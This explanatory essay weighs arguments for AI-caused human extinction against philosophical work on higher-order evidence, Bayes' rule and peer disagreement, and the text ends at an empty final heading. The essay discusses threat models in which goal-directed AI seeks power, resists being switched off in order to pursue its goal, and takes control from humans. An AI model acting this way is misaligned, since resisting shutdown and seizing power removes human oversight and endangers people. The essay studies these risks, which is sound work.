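# Weighing persuasive arguments for AI catastrophe against evidence that persuasive arguments often mislead

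## The case for AI catastrophe and the two kinds of evidence about it

The catastrophe argument, made by some researchers, is that highly capable AI systems with goals at odds with human welfare will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. Following it requires no mathematics, and many people who work through it cannot find a faulty step. Most of them know that an argument can seem right at every step and still have a false conclusion. How this should affect their confidence is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers have examined this question mostly through cases unrelated to AI, such as pilots short of oxygen, or believers who realise that a different upbringing would have given them a different religion.

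Some of the people who make the case for catastrophe build AI themselves. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from the models of 2026 low but worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. He did not explain how extinction would happen.

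Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that charge alongside its reporters' own impression, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, that the fear is real. Other experts and forecasters give figures above and below Hubinger's ten per cent, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubted that trading such figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent can give the argument real weight and still think its conclusion more likely false than true, so the question is how much confidence the argument deserves.

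### The argument in three premises

Hubinger's post gave a number without the reasoning behind it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set the reasoning out in order to look for holes in it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), drew on countless conversations with people who worry about AI. A later version, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. It begins with two assumptions. Humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, meaning systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. And nobody will take further special action to reduce the danger. The second assumption is no forecast. The argument is supposed to help people decide whether to act, so it describes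 what happens if they don't. The premises, slightly reworded, are these:

1. If people build superhuman AI, at least some of the systems will probably be goal-directed: they will systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others.
2. The outcomes that these systems prefer will probably be about as bad, for humans, as extinction.
3. Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future away from humans, either quickly or bit by bit.

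It follows that superhuman AI will probably, by default, bring about a future as bad as extinction.

The case for expecting goal-directed systems is largely commercial, since an owner who can give a system an objective no longer has to work out what to do next. Grace adds that training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody asked for, and that a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences may come under pressure to resolve the inconsistencies, which would make it more single-minded over time. People disagree about how much goal-directedness these factors would produce. Grace imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy through a vast stock of reflexes and never looks for strange new ways to do so. AI Impacts gives the example of a horse, which is useful without being strongly driven toward any particular state of the universe. There is also some experimental evidence from *The Hot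 Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave models from 2025 the same tasks many times and split their errors into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. The varying share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, so the researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

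Developers will try to give AI systems good goals, but nobody has a description of human goals that a machine could use, and machine learning may well leave a system with goals its developers didn't intend. A slightly wrong goal becomes deadly through instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means serve almost any end. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee otherwise, and an agent that wants almost anything has a reason to want resources and power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalizes this idea using decision theory and finds at least an element of truth in it. The paper also proves that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power, and in those cases the idea doesn't predict what the agent will do. It predicts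 more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Other critics accept that power is useful but doubt that AI systems' goals will be far from human values. Grace observes that image generators do not leave noses off faces, and that a system that learned human values equally well might be close enough. In January 2026 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable, because models had become markedly better behaved over the second half of 2025. He agreed with Hubinger that nobody has solved it for superintelligence.

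The remaining premise concerns capability. A superhuman system might improve itself rapidly and overpower everyone, or many such systems might accumulate wealth and influence until humans no longer decide much. Grace objects that humans came to dominate the planet by pooling and storing what they learned, not through individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists alive. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species and treat it as a "normal" technology akin to electricity. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to them and disputes, among other things, their view that people can keep AI under control without aligning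 it.

AI Impacts describes the argument as "suggestive but not watertight". The group thinks each premise has substantial probability and the conclusion is therefore too probable to neglect, but does not say how probable. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists nine other arguments for the same conclusion, including the worry that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, though several of the ten describe the same scenario in different terms.

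### A pilot short of oxygen

The examples of horses, coffee and the 2025 models are all first-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears directly on whether catastrophe will happen, however strong or weak it is. Such evidence includes facts about how developers train AI systems and how the systems behave. A reader who has weighed all of it can still ask how well they weighed it. Evidence about that is called higher-order evidence, and it includes fatigue, bias, a poor track record, and disagreement from someone equally thoughtful and well informed.

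Philosophers usually explain the distinction with a case called Hypoxia. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, dials and maps, knowing that together they support one answer or the other to a degree of about 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she notices her altitude, which puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the sufferer feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at that height get the right answer only half the time.

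The gauges, dials and maps are Aisha's first-order evidence, and the altitude is her higher-order evidence. The altitude doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, but many philosophers think it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific as confident as she was a minute ago. If they are right, this is a case of higher-order defeat, in which a belief loses its justification because of evidence that the believer reasoned badly in reaching it.

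Aisha's case differs from a more familiar one that is easily confused with it. Someone sees a white wall that looks red and believes it is red, until a friend points out the red lamp shining on it. Epistemologists call the effect of the lamp undercutting defeat, because it cuts the link between how the wall looks and what colour it is. The viewer gives up the belief, but it was sensible before the news about the lamp, since walls that look red usually are red. Richard Feldman, who pressed this comparison in 2005, pointed out that Aisha cannot say the same about her own belief. Once she takes the altitude seriously, she has to wonder whether the gauges ever supported her answer and whether she read them properly.

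The lamp and the altitude also differ in which beliefs they threaten. The lamp threatens only the belief that the wall is red, so someone who thought the wall was white could ignore it. The altitude would have threatened any conclusion Aisha reached up there. Higher-order evidence applies regardless of a belief's content in this way, as Joshua DiPaolo has argued. This is awkward for readers of the catastrophe argument, because if persuasive arguments often mislead, so do persuasive rebuttals, and a reader who finds the horse decisive has the same reason for doubt.

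David Christensen stressed the other difference, which is that the altitude gives only Aisha a reason for doubt. A colleague on the ground with the same figures can still trust his own sums. The analogy with AI is weaker here. A bad night's sleep affects one reader, but if the problem is a general human weakness for neat arguments, it is hard to say who is unaffected. Aisha also has a specific number, one half, while a reader of the catastrophe argument knows only that persuasive arguments "often" mislead.

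Aisha has three options, and each leaves its defenders with something to explain. She can lower her confidence that she has enough fuel. Philosophers who recommend this must explain how a fact that has nothing to do with fuel can defeat a belief that her instruments still support. She can keep her confidence and dismiss the worry about hypoxia, since she did get the sum right. But she would feel just as sure if she had got it wrong, so her defenders must explain why she isn't simply being dogmatic. Or she can stay confident about the fuel, because the gauges support that, while doubting that her evidence supports what she believes, because of the altitude. Epistemologists call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. Its defenders must explain how it can be reasonable to hold a belief while thinking that one's evidence doesn't support it.

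### Credence and Bayes' rule

To say how far confidence should move, one needs a way to measure it. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The credence someone holds before taking a piece of evidence or an argument into account is the prior. What the evidence does to the prior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds:

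odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4, a credence of 0.2. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is three times as probable if the patient is sick, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a credence of about 0.43. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive, or about 43%, are sick.

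So even after a positive result from a fairly good test, this patient is more likely healthy than sick. If only one person in a thousand were sick, the credence that the patient is sick after the same result would be about 0.003. And if the test also came back positive for 90% of healthy people, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the doctor would learn nothing from the result.

One can treat Aisha's conclusion as a test result of this last kind. Suppose that pilots at her altitude get the answer right half the time, whether or not the tank is full enough. Then she is just as likely to conclude "enough fuel" when there is too little as when there is plenty. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her credence returns to what it was before she did the sum. That may still be high if she always fills the tank before a long flight. This calculation leaves out the gauges, and the philosophers disagree about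 whether she may leave them out when they are in front of her.

The same reasoning applies to a reader who meets an argument for AI catastrophe and cannot find a flaw in it. How much this should change the reader's credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the experience is if catastrophe is coming with how probable it is if not. If clever people can build equally convincing cases for false claims about the future, the two probabilities are close and the reader's credence should hardly move. If false claims seldom attract arguments that survive scrutiny, it should move a good deal. Critics who accuse Anthropic of hype are making a similar point about Hubinger's post. Fair or not, their charge is that a company in search of attention would welcome such warnings whether or not the danger was real.

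A reader can also ignore all this and estimate how probable each of the three premises is from what is known about AI. The two methods can give very different estimates.

### Five answers

Three of the answers to the reader's predicament lower confidence in AI catastrophe. One is to set convincing arguments aside, on the grounds that being unable to refute a case is not enough reason to be moved by it. The conciliatory view holds that people should shift their credence when equally reliable people disagree with them or when they see some other sign of their own error. Debunking arguments hold that belief in AI catastrophe is untrustworthy if its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. The steadfast view, by contrast, allows someone who has judged the first-order evidence correctly to keep their conclusion despite higher-order doubts. Level-splitting bases the belief about catastrophe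 on the first-order evidence and uses the higher-order evidence only to judge whether that belief is rational.

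## Setting convincing arguments aside

Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, from his blog Slate Star Codex, is a well-known defence of refusing to be moved by a good argument. Alexander, a psychiatrist, first published it in 2013 and reposted it in 2019. It doesn't mention AI. It starts with a friend's complaint that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, since they won't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people.

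When Alexander was young, he read pseudohistory. The best of it was *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who redated much of the ancient past and believed that Venus had once been a comet. The book seemed so plainly right that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they were so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed it. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and changed his mind several more times as he kept reading.

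Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some wrote almost as well as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but they contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood could be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these four theories can be right, so at least three were false even though they had seemed practically proven. Alexander could work this out without knowing anything about the ancient Near East. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and since he didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

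Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up on escape after enough failed attempts. Alexander applies the term to giving up on evaluating arguments. If someone offers him a good case that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians describe, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

Setting aside a convincing argument seems less cowardly given how easily a skilled arguer can win while wrong. Alexander thinks he could demolish an average uneducated person's position on most topics, whether or not he was right, and that specialists who have spent their lives honing a case could do the same to him. Anyone who believed every argument they couldn't answer could be manipulated by any persuasive politician, swindler or suitor. He guesses that part of the reason so many terrorists are educated people, often engineers, may be that people clever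 enough never to have lost an argument have had no reason to distrust one. Even the smartest people he knows set some arguments aside. For example, he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that everyone is probably living in a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

### How much being convinced is worth

Alexander reasons that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so one should keep one's prior.

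Suppose a reader's prior for a certain kind of startling claim is 2%, and that when such a claim is true, the reader finds the argument for it convincing 90% of the time. Of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true, and the reader is convinced by the arguments for 18 of them. The other 980 are false. How likely the reader should think a claim is after hearing a convincing argument for it depends on how many of those 980 also have convincing arguments.

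| How often arguments for false claims convince | False claims that convince | True claims that convince | Credence once the reader finds the argument convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 882 | 18 | 2% |
| 60% | 588 | 18 | about 3% |
| 5% | 49 | 18 | about 27% |

The last figure depends far more on how often false claims convince the reader than on how often true ones do. If true claims always convinced the reader, it would rise only from 27% to 29%. If false claims convinced the reader 10% of the time instead of 5%, it would drop to about 16%. It would reach even odds only if false claims of this kind convinced the reader less than 2% of the time.

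Researchers have measured how often misleading cases persuade people in various settings, but a reader weighing arguments for AI catastrophe needs the rate for themselves and for this kind of claim. That rate will be higher if the people making the case are skilled. Skilled advocates also convince more often when they are right, but that rate can't go above 100%, so skill tends to bring the two rates closer together.

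The number of attempts matters too. Suppose an argument for a false claim has only a 5% chance of convincing the reader. If the reader hears ten independent arguments for that claim, the chance that at least one convinces them is about 40%. If the claim were true, at least one would almost certainly convince them, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 2.5, and a reader convinced by one of the ten should move from 2% to about 5%. AI Impacts' ten arguments overlap too much to count as ten independent attempts. But supporters of the catastrophe argument have also been rewriting it for years, and a new reader tends to see only the version they kept.

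Alexander's refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right goes further than his own rule. The rule gives a convincing argument a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves a credence of 2% at 2% rather than reducing it to zero. The difference matters little when the subject is the Bronze Age. But a 2% chance of human extinction would be alarming, so a reader who set the catastrophe argument aside completely might still, depending on their prior, have good reason to worry.

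### The visitors in robes

In 2016 the programmer and writer Maciej Cegłowski applied Alexander's essay to AI in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). The title comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a machine as intelligent as a human could rapidly redesign itself into something far more powerful, with disastrous results. Cegłowski sets out six premises for this argument, several of them hard to reject (thinking minds exist, and brains obey ordinary physics). He then imagines a robot built to tell jokes that spends a weekend improving itself and becomes so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He offers this caricature to his audience as a vaccination.

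Cegłowski had reason to distrust his own conviction. In his twenties, he used to drive home at night through Vermont forests, listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was extremely persuadable, and he gets the same feeling when he reads about superintelligence.

Cegłowski's main illustration is a group of visitors in funny robes who come to the front door, believing that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. The householder asks all the sensible questions for an hour and is completely persuaded. Cegłowski calls this the inside view, which engages with the case on its merits and finds it ironclad. But the visitors also wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the householder's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski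 calls this the outside view, a term he uses for anything about a claim's form and setting that looks bad. Forecasters usually use the term more exactly, to mean judging a claim by how similar claims have fared, without examining its content.

Few people would tell the householder to join, but the story works because cults have a bad record and the robes and beads are good evidence that these visitors belong to one. The people who make the case for AI catastrophe now include insiders such as Hubinger, whose warning is more like an engineer's doubts about his own bridge than a stranger's prophecy. Critics who suspect hype would say that an insider with a financial stake is not much more credible than a stranger.

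Some of what Cegłowski counts as outside evidence doesn't bear on whether superintelligence is dangerous. He says that belief in superintelligence makes people grandiose, encourages rich men to think they are Batman, and distracts a wealthy industry from the poverty around it, all of which could be true even if superintelligence is dangerous. His comparison with religion is a better kind of objection because it concerns where the belief comes from.

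Besides the outside view, he offers eleven arguments on the merits in Idle Words, to which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, later replied. One is that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control. His example is the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed to defeat the local emus in the 1930s. He also argues that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they will hardly manage to write flawless values into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. This argument helps his opponents, who cite the same difficulty as one reason to expect AI systems to have bad goals. He describes AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about and inaccessible to experiment. That description fit 2016 better than it fits the present, because researchers such as Hägele and colleagues can now test some of the premises on working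 models.

The talk also opens with an alarming argument that nobody set aside. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked the physicists whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski calls this a legitimate concern. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. He says they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions are straightforward and were fairly well understood. There are no comparable laws for the behaviour of a superhuman AI, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of catastrophe and claims to have ruled it out.

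### Whether Alexander's conditions hold for AI

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases other than "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". Most readers of the catastrophe argument know little about machine learning, but it's harder to say whether the argument is of an infamously deceptive kind. Pseudohistory earned its reputation because historians went through the books and found them worthless. Predictions of the end of the world have a bad reputation too, but part of the dispute about AI is whether the catastrophe argument belongs with them or with ordinary warnings about dangerous machines.

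Readers can test how gullible they are on this subject by repeating Alexander's experiment with the case for catastrophe, then Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology, then the AI Futures Project's reply. If they find each one decisive in turn, they have learned that their own conviction is worth little here. Readers who find one clearly weaker than the others learn less than they might hope, because Alexander also felt sure at every stage.

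The bigger difficulty is deciding what to rely on instead. Alexander gave up on his own judgement about the Bronze Age because professors of archaeology, who know far more about it than he does, agree that Velikovsky was wrong. A reader who gives up on judging AI finds no such agreement among Hubinger, Leike, Narayanan and Kapoor. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, thinks the problem is more basic than disagreement among experts, because people no longer share any standard for justifying claims about the future. In the month he was writing, some people were forecasting economic growth of 100% a year and others were forecasting complete annihilation.

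So "stick with the prior" is less useful advice for AI than for ancient history, where the prior came from the professors' verdict. With AI, the prior may be little more than a sense of what sounds weird, which, as Alexander points out, depends on the company one keeps. People who grow up around believers in astrology find it weird to say that astrology doesn't work, and it probably sounds weird in some San Francisco offices to say that AI will turn out fine.

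Doctors have a better way of deciding when to change their minds. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore the new studies because so many studies are wrong. Responsible doctors change their minds only after repeated studies and meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) support a finding. False claims seldom pass that test, so it corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. Researchers can't run repeated trials of human extinction, but they can test individual premises of the arguments that predict it.

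Alexander is still glad that some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness, a concession that matters a good deal for AI. Such people are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but he thinks only they can notice when a basic belief that everyone accepts is wrong, and publicise the error until ordinary people are willing to consider it. If everyone set strange arguments aside, nobody would find the correct ones. The rule is therefore a policy for most people, not everyone, and those who follow it still need some way to tell when someone who doesn't has found a correct argument.

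Deferring to respectable opinion does not reliably protect people from convincing but wrong arguments. In the comments under the Slate Star Codex essay, a law student researching the history of eugenics reported that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a justice the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons. If he simply refused to be persuaded, his dissent is evidence in favour of refusing. But a citizen of the time who set the arguments aside and trusted eminent people would have ended up supporting sterilisation.

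### Alexander and Pinker in 2026

By 2026 Alexander was defending an argument that many people want to set aside, the case for AI catastrophe. He had co-written *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. On 20 September he challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

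Pinker gave his fullest explanation of his distrust before the challenge, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people who worry about AI of a "bad epistemic habit". He said they start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from there, adding one dubious assumption after another, without enough contact with cognitive psychology, the history of technology or real AI. Long chains of reasoning are indeed weaker than they feel. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, all five hold only about a third of the time. But a third is a very high chance of extinction, so a chain of that length doesn't make the risk negligible unless some of the assumptions are much less than 80% likely.

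Pinker turned the debate down. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward zingers and dominance and depend on who is in the audience. He preferred bets on verifiable predictions to a vote on who was more persuasive. Alexander had made a similar point about Velikovsky, that if the better debater wins whichever side is right, the audience learns nothing from the result. Pinker also stood by his claim that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

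In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026), who had proposed a debate, agrees that debates are bad for finding the truth. He denies that his case depends on the kind of reasoning Pinker distrusts. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass human beings. He says he needs nothing more "philosophically dubious than this". He accepts that progress must level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human level.

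He also criticized Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022 language models couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did it easily, and by the time of the letter an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Pinker asks for verifiable predictions like these, and his were wrong. They show that refusing to be persuaded also leads to errors, which people seldom count because they don't remember the arguments they ignored.

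The trend supports only the catastrophe argument's starting assumption, that superhuman AI is coming. It doesn't show that such systems would have goals deadly to humans, and for that Alexander needs further, less simple arguments. The satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) describes Alexander and Pinker as disagreeing about these further premises. In its account, Alexander expects machines to acquire goals their builders never intended and people to hand over power to them, while Pinker sees intelligence as a mechanism and AI's dependence on human-supplied chips and electricity as a safeguard.

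Pinker replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens by quoting the massacre in *AI 2027* at length. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and he doesn't think such figures deserve trust. Robbins quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which announces a podcast interview with Pinker, Shermer asks where these precise-sounding estimates come from.

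The invented numbers from earlier give a rough idea of how rarely false claims would have to convince a reader for persuasiveness alone to justify Alexander's figures. A reader who began at 2% could reach one in five only if false claims of this kind convinced them about 7% of the time, and one in three only if the rate was below 4%. False claims convinced Velikovsky's young reader far more often than that. Alexander can reply that he knows the subject and can point to the trend, so he isn't relying on the feeling of being convinced, and that his essay always made an exception for fields that people know. Pinker can claim the same exception, having spent his career studying the mind. Most of their readers can't, and could find either letter convincing because both are very well written.

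## Keeping your own verdict on the argument (the steadfast view)

Alexander and Pinker have read each other's letters, and neither has changed his mind. According to the steadfast view, if one of them has judged the evidence correctly, he may be reasonable to keep his opinion, while the other is being unreasonable, however sure he feels.

Thomas Kelly (2006) set out an early version of this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. The paper concerns epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question because they know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free of bias. Kelly argued that it can be reasonable for someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence to remain just as confident in their belief after learning that a peer disagrees.

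This seems unfair to the peer. If neither party is the better judge, neither seems entitled to assume the other made the mistake, so perhaps both should adopt a view between the two. Kelly replied that they differ in how well each weighed the evidence this time, and that this difference matters. A chess player can lose a game to someone of equal skill. Similarly, someone can think a peer got this question wrong without thinking less of the peer's general ability. Which of them is being reasonable usually depends on whose conclusion the evidence supports.

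Kelly also suspected that people who give weight to a peer's opinion are counting the same evidence twice. An insurance company charges teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. If the company could see exactly how recklessly one teenager drives, it would no longer need the driver's age. Statisticians say that the driving record "screens off" the age. A peer's reasons may screen off the peer's opinion in the same way. A researcher who expects AI to be catastrophic will cite how developers train AI systems and why power is useful to a system with almost any goal, but she won't cite her own belief. A reader who has considered all her reasons may have nothing left to learn from that belief.

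Whether anyone disagrees can also be an accident. If a tyrant executed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, the survivors' agreement would not be evidence that they were right. Similarly, if every sceptic about AI catastrophe retired tomorrow, the case that AI is a normal technology would be as strong as it is today. Kelly granted that living opponents are useful, because people tend to give a view little thought until they meet someone who holds it.

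He also accepted that people should give considerable weight to the judgement of those who know more or are better at judging the question. Few readers of the catastrophe argument are peers of the researchers who dispute it. His argument might justify Hubinger in disregarding an equally expert critic, but someone who has read one book about AI can't use it to disregard either of them.

### A thousand mathematicians

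Michael Titelbaum defended a stronger version in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015). His slogan is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Misleading evidence can make it rational to believe many false things, such as that a guilty man is innocent, but Titelbaum denies that it can ever make it rational to hold a false belief about what rationality requires.

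His argument starts from a premise that most philosophers accept, that epistemic akrasia (holding a belief you consider irrational) is irrational. Suppose that a woman's evidence requires her to believe something, but clever people tell her that believing it would be irrational, and their testimony makes it rational for her to agree. If she agrees and still holds the belief, she is akratic. If she agrees and doesn't hold it, she lacks a belief that her evidence requires. She is irrational in both cases, so the testimony can't have made it rational for her to agree.

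Titelbaum applies this to Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem. Greg gets the right answer and Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum thinks Greg should keep his answer when he hears Ben's. One objection is that Greg should surely give way if a thousand people who are much better at arithmetic all told him he was wrong, and if so, it seems that even Ben should move him a little. Titelbaum replies that it would be irrational for Greg to agree with the thousand, because he would have to believe that the figures in front of him never supported his answer, which is a false belief about what his evidence required. Since even a thousand experts shouldn't change Greg's mind, Titelbaum concludes that Ben shouldn't either.

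Many people will think that this shows something is wrong with the premises. Even those who accept the conclusion can't easily apply it to AI. Titelbaum's thesis covers mistakes that a person could discover by reasoning alone, and he allows that a mistake may have to be fairly accessible to count as irrational. An error in arithmetic can meet that standard. It is much less clear that what people know about machine learning requires a credence in catastrophe of 2%, 20% or any other single number. If the evidence permits a range, people could keep quite different figures without any of them having made a mistake.

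Declan Smithies defended the steadfast view as an account of ideal rationality in a 2019 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. For Smithies, an ideally rational thinker always knows what rationality requires in their situation, so evidence that they have reasoned badly could never mislead them. Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, is not such a thinker. Her gauges justify believing that they support her answer, but she isn't sensitive enough to evidence to hold that belief in a justified way. Smithies concludes that the best she can do is stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. This is a form of akrasia, and he recommends it to ordinary people even though he defends the steadfast view.

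Kelly himself retreated somewhat from the steadfast view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010). He imagines a mathematician who, working alone, correctly proves a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, taking care that they don't influence each other, and every one of them declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, even though she is right. He also thinks that if the whole profession's disagreement should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should already have lowered it a little. She doesn't occupy "the God's eye point of view" on who has judged the proof correctly, and giving that colleague's verdict no weight would mean treating it as certain that the colleague is the one who blundered.

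Kelly calls his later position the total evidence view, because the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count. A genuine proof is such strong evidence that one peer's doubt doesn't outweigh it. When two peers are equally confident of opposite answers, their disagreement shifts the total evidence towards suspending judgement. The opinions of enough peers can outweigh the original evidence, but only if the peers reached them independently. Many of the people who give probabilities of extinction from AI have read the same books and argued with one another for years, so the opinions of a hundred of them are weaker evidence than those of a hundred independent judges.

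The total evidence view is more plausible than Titelbaum's but harder to apply. Kelly thinks there is no general answer to how much each kind of evidence should count. It depends on how strong the original evidence is, which is the very thing people disagree about in the case of AI.

### The pilot's plan before take-off

The best technical support for the steadfast view comes from asking what Aisha, a cargo pilot, would want her future self to believe if she could decide before take-off. Miriam Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why this question supports the view. Aisha starts at even odds on having enough fuel, correctly concludes from the gauges that she has enough, and only then hears from ground control about the hypoxia.

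Suppose that someone had asked the pilot, before boarding, how likely the fuel was to last if the gauges were to show exactly those readings. The pilot would have given a high figure. Now suppose that the questioner had added, "and if you were hypoxic when you read them?" The figure would have been the same, because a shortage of oxygen in the pilot's brain doesn't use up any fuel:

P(enough fuel | readings) = P(enough fuel | readings and hypoxia)

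So a pilot who wanted to be as accurate as possible, and could choose in advance what to believe in that situation, would choose high confidence and ignore the warning. Sophie Horowitz and Schoenfield conclude that higher-order evidence is predictably misleading, meaning that if rationality requires people to heed it, it will tend to take an ideally rational thinker further from the truth.

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. One common score for a credence is its squared distance from the truth, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the gauges support one answer to degree 0.99, as Aisha's do, and a hypoxic pilot reads them correctly half the time.

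| What the pilot does after the warning | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Holds a credence of 0.99 in the answer that the gauges really support | 0.01 |
| Goes back to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Holds a credence of 0.99 in whichever answer seems right | 0.49 |

The top row supports the steadfast view, and the bottom row shows what that case leaves out. Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late would do best to follow a plan to leave at 10:30, but should make a plan to leave at 10. The best plan for the pilot to follow is to believe what the gauges support. But a hypoxic pilot who makes that plan will carry it out wrongly half the time, and will then be almost certain of the wrong answer, so it is better to plan to go back to 0.5. With these numbers, staying at 0.99 is better than going back to 0.5 only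 if the pilot reads the gauges correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

Horowitz objects to judging plans by their results. The plan with the best results might be to eat a sandwich before thinking, which has nothing to do with evidence. The best plan might also differ from person to person, in which case there is no general argument for giving way to doubts. It does seem to differ when the arguments are for strange conclusions. Someone who has often picked out the sound ones might do well to plan to trust their own judgement, but the young Alexander, who changed sides with every book about Velikovsky, would have done badly with that plan.

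### The Wright brothers and the alchemists

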